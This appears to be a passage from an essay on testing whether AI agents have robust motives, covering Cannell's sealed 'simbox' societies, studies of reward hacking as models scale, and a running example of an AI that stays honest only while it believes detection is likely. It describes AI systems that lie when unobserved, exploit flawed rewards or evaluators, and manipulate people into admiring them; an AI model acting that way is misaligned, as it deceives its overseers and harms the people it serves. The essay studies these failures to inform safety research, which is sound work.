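Either of the two helping drives can make an agent helpful at present, but new technology may do the most to make their effects differ. Byrnes expects that a powerful AI with only Sympathy Reward would maximise pleasure, perhaps by keeping everyone strapped to tables on heroin drips. The AI in the pessimist's example would instead rewire people to admire it. Neither outcome is possible in a world without the necessary technology.

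A capable agent may learn what a test rewards without acting on it. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the language model Llama 3 8B Instruct scored highest in one comparison for how well it modelled an automated evaluator, but it exploited the evaluator less often than the other models trained to follow instructions. An observer who saw only its behaviour would have underestimated how well it modelled the evaluator.

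### Cannell's simulated societies

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI and the brain, has proposed a way to make some of these differences testable. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), he argues that researchers must test powerful AI before releasing it, and that testing it in the real world would be reckless. He would instead test it in "simboxes", simulated societies sealed off from the outside.

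The simplest simbox could be a text adventure run by a language model. Later ones would resemble Minecraft, and eventually agents of human-level ability would grow up, cooperate and compete in rich fantasy worlds. Human judges would score how each agent behaved when its choices affected others. The agents would never receive these scores, so they couldn't learn to please the judges. By repeating the tests as agents became more capable, researchers would develop what Cannell calls "alignment scaling theories" to predict how a design will behave when it is larger and no longer confined to a simbox.

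The most demanding test comes at the end of a world's history, when one agent has acquired overwhelming magical power. It can either sacrifice its own life to bring all the others back to life and give them lasting power, or rule forever to their detriment. Magic stands in for technology throughout, with equivalents of nuclear weapons, nanotechnology and the copying of minds into computers. Magic could also solve the problem in the lying example, because an agent with a spell of perfect secrecy would believe that its risk of detection was zero.

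The agents must not know that they are in a simulation. Cannell would raise them in worlds without computers, where they would have no concept of a simulation. He thinks religion is the greater difficulty. An agent that expects a god to reward altruism after death has a selfish reason to be altruistic, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about its motives. An agent with an approval drive would also have a reason to behave well even when alone, because it would believe the god was always watching. World designers would therefore need belief systems without divine judgement, or with judgement on something unrelated to altruism. Cannell finds some encouragement in Confucianism, which took little interest in an afterlife, and in the Greek philosophers, who explored many different beliefs more than two thousand years ago.

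In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes replied that simbox testing is an excellent idea and that researchers should start building the tools for it now, but he would treat it mainly as an extra layer of protection. He argues that simboxes help most when a theory explains why a design should be safe and how it might fail, because researchers can then build worlds that provoke those failures. He is much less comfortable with tinkering until the simulated agents behave well. A simbox differs from reality in many ways, including its agents' ignorance of computers, so the same training procedure could produce kind agents in the simbox and dangerous ones outside.

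Cannell answered that being born in AD 0 rather than AD 2000 seems to have made little difference to human alignment, and that a useful design should be at least as robust. He also expects most progress to come from tinkering, as it did in the rest of deep learning. His comparison is only partly reassuring, because people in both periods thought at human speed and lived among others of similar ability. Byrnes fears that neither would be true of an AI.

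Cannell's argument that simboxes are safe also implies that they are weaker tests. He says that a simbox can contain a design with superhuman potential because ability depends on knowledge. A genius raised in a village in 400 BC would at best become a Plato, and more likely a farmer. An experiment that produces the farmer shows only how the design behaves with a farmer's knowledge, even if the farmer is given great magical power.

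### Does behaviour change smoothly as agents become more capable?

If behaviour changed gradually with ability, weak agents would give some warning of what strong ones will do. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for such warnings in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained neural networks on each, and made the networks between 100 and 10,000 times larger. With five of the rewards, larger networks did worse by the true objective. In four of those cases, the drop was sudden and came with a new kind of behaviour.

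One of the sudden changes involved a car joining a motorway. The designer wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged, slowing the traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. Stopping can raise the average speed. Suppose there are ten cars on the motorway, and all 11 would travel at 20 metres per second if the car merged. If it stops and the other ten travel at 24, the average is 21.8, although the stopped car never finishes its journey. An observer who had watched only small networks couldn't have told a reward for speed from a reward for short journeys. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends will miss some cases of reward hacking.

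A gradual change in ability can easily cause a sudden change in behaviour. In the lying example, an AI might get steadily better at hiding its lies, so that its risk of being caught falls from 50% to 20% to 5%. Its behaviour stays the same until the risk falls below 1%.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that finds the best policy for a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes and imperfectly matches what its designer wants. They prove that, under certain conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable agent brings about a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. They give the example of a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network. It falls over and lies there, so watching it doesn't show whether its reward is a good one. The theorem doesn't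 show that real environments meet its conditions, but it describes one way that tests on weak agents can be uninformative.

Recent experiments with language models show no single pattern in how reward hacking changes with model size. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the rate of reward hacking under one flawed reward fell from 43% at 2 billion parameters to 19% at 8 billion and 18% at 32 billion. A better reward lowered the largest model's rate to 12%. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* instead describes something like a threshold, since a model with 1.5 billion parameters hardly learned to exploit the evaluator.

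An effect can reverse as models get larger. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that a form of further training reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs with models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. At 70 billion, no run showed a reduction and the rate of hacking rose by 23 percentage points on average, though there were only about ten runs at that size. The researchers suspect that larger models exploit a reward more coherently, which would make reward hacking harder to disrupt.

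Scale may affect random errors differently from systematic ones. In a synthetic task in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), larger models made far fewer systematic errors on long sequences, but their inconsistency fell much less. If that holds more widely, some failures of large models will look more like random error than the pursuit of a wrong goal, and an experimenter could mistake one for the other.

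The effect of ability is hard to isolate by comparing different companies' models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9% across leading models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that such differences also reflect training, prompts and the choice of tasks. In its example, one DeepSeek model exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, and a related version with extra reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%.

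Early behaviour is a poor guide to later behaviour, even within a single training run. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict when at least half of a model's attempts will involve reward hacking. A model that hardly hacks at first may discover a trick and then use it more and more, and the same starting model can reach that threshold at very different times under different training procedures. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, says the gap between a flawed reward and the true one grows predictably as training pushes harder on the flawed reward, but it also predicts a critical transition as models grow.

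These models were all first trained on human writing, so they are imperfect evidence about what a reward would teach an agent trained from scratch. But they do show that a smooth trend under one reward is not a reason to expect a smooth trend under another.

### Giving weak agents power

In a simulation, the programmer can make an agent powerful without making it clever, often in a small world that takes little compute to run.

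| What a powerful agent might have | How a simple simulation could supply it | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| No risk of detection | Hide its actions from every other agent | Whether it would find its own way to hide them |
| Technology that changes feelings | Add one lever that makes a companion happy and another that makes the companion admire it | Technology that nobody has thought of |
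| Much greater speed | Let the other agents act only on every hundredth step | A whole lifetime at that speed |
| Unchecked rule | Make it a ruler whom nobody can remove | What it would do with a better understanding of its subjects |

The two levers make a particularly good test. An agent with Sympathy Reward should pull the lever for happiness, and an agent with Approval Reward should pull the lever for admiration, whereas in ordinary life both agents would help the companion.

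The agents should keep learning after they gain power. Otherwise a ruler may keep behaving well out of habit. Byrnes's pessimist predicts that good behaviour will decay without real approval or shame, so the ruler would also need to stay in power for a long time.

This method can show what an agent does with a power it has been given, but not which powers a smarter agent would seek or invent. A weak agent may leave the admiration lever alone because it hasn't understood what the lever does.

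### Extrapolating from what the agent expects

In the lying example, both AIs behave the same way at every risk of detection above 1%, but their estimates of a lie's value respond differently to the risk. The AI that fears detection values a lie at 1 − 100p, where p is the risk, which gives −49 at 50%, −19 at 20% and −4 at 5%. These points lie on a straight line that reaches zero at 1%. The AI that dislikes lying values a lie at −4 whatever the risk. A programmer who can read these estimates from the agent's network can tell the two apart without lowering the risk below 5%.

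If the agents are somewhat random, their mistakes reveal the same thing. Suppose both follow the softmax model with a β of 1. At a risk of 5%, each lies about 1.8% of the time. At 10%, the AI that dislikes lying still lies 1.8% of the time, but the AI that fears detection lies only about once in 8,000 choices. Reaching expected odds of 20 to 1 at that risk would take about 40 choices if the AI dislikes lying and about 170 if it fears detection.

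Both methods assume that the line continues below 5%. If the agent stops considering detection once the risk becomes inconceivable, the line breaks in a range that nobody can observe. An agent's estimates for actions it rarely takes may also be inaccurate.

Researchers have had some success with other kinds of forecasts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a small test to predict how often a rare behaviour will occur in up to 1,000 times as many queries. It assumes that the later queries resemble the tested ones, so the method can handle more queries but not a new kind of power. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits curves that predict performance from the amount of computation used in training, but argues that no such laws hold for arbitrary environments.

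*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes agents so that a few new tasks are enough to forecast their worst behaviour in use. This could help someone decide whether to release an agent, but it is less useful for identifying a drive, because the fine-tuning changes the agent under study.

### Rulers and neural circuits

Some people have already held great power. Unlike simulated agents, they had real human drives, and both of Byrnes's two voices appeal to their example. But they are weak evidence. People who gain such power are unlikely to have typical drives, and nobody knows how they would have behaved without it. Their power also had limits. Byrnes notes that Lee Kuan Yew's was not absolute. A ruler who fears a coup or the verdict of history may still believe the risk of punishment is well above 1%. A cruel ruler therefore shows that human drives don't always restrain the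 powerful, but a decent one is harder to interpret, because he may have had robust motives or may have felt watched.

Ordinary differences between people may tell us more. Byrnes thinks personalities vary partly because people's inborn drives differ in strength, and he plans to compare his theory with the large literature on personality. The comparison could show which mixture of drives tends to produce people who are honest when honesty is unpopular.

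Evidence from the brain has the advantage of not requiring an extreme situation. If researchers could trace the circuit that makes lying unpleasant, they might learn whether it responds to the lie or to the thought of someone's reaction. Byrnes thinks a complete map of the connections in a human brain, plus much work to interpret it, might yield a detailed model of human emotions, but he doesn't expect one soon. Even a perfect account of the reward wouldn't answer his main question, because it wouldn't show what that reward teaches an agent that thinks 100 times faster than everyone around it.

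### Choosing a design that is acceptable either way

When tests can't show which hypothesis is true, a designer can look for an arrangement that works under both. In the lying example, both versions of the AI are honest as long as they believe the risk of detection is above 1%. A designer who can keep it above 5% doesn't need to know which version they have.

Suppose that unsupervised use of the AI is worth 10 if it dislikes lying and −1,000 if it only fears detection, and that closely supervised use is worth 3 in either case. Unsupervised use is then better only if the probability that the AI dislikes lying is above 99.3%. Tests that leave that probability at 50% fall far short of justifying unsupervised use.

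Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different argument. In their model, limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable results, but it is difficult to find that amount and keep to it. The more capable an AI becomes, the harder it is for people to keep its risk of detection above 1%.

Competition makes restraint harder still, because Byrnes assumes that once one group has built a human-like AI, others will follow within a year or two at most. A limit observed by only one group would therefore not protect anyone for long. He leans towards an AI that loves working out the truth and tells people its conclusions but leaves the decisions to them. Such an AI would think about most new technologies before anyone built them, which would delay some of the situations that nobody can test. It might still change its view of the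 world, and with it the meaning of its values, just by thinking hard about philosophy. Byrnes expects this plan to fail, but every other plan he can think of seems worse to him.
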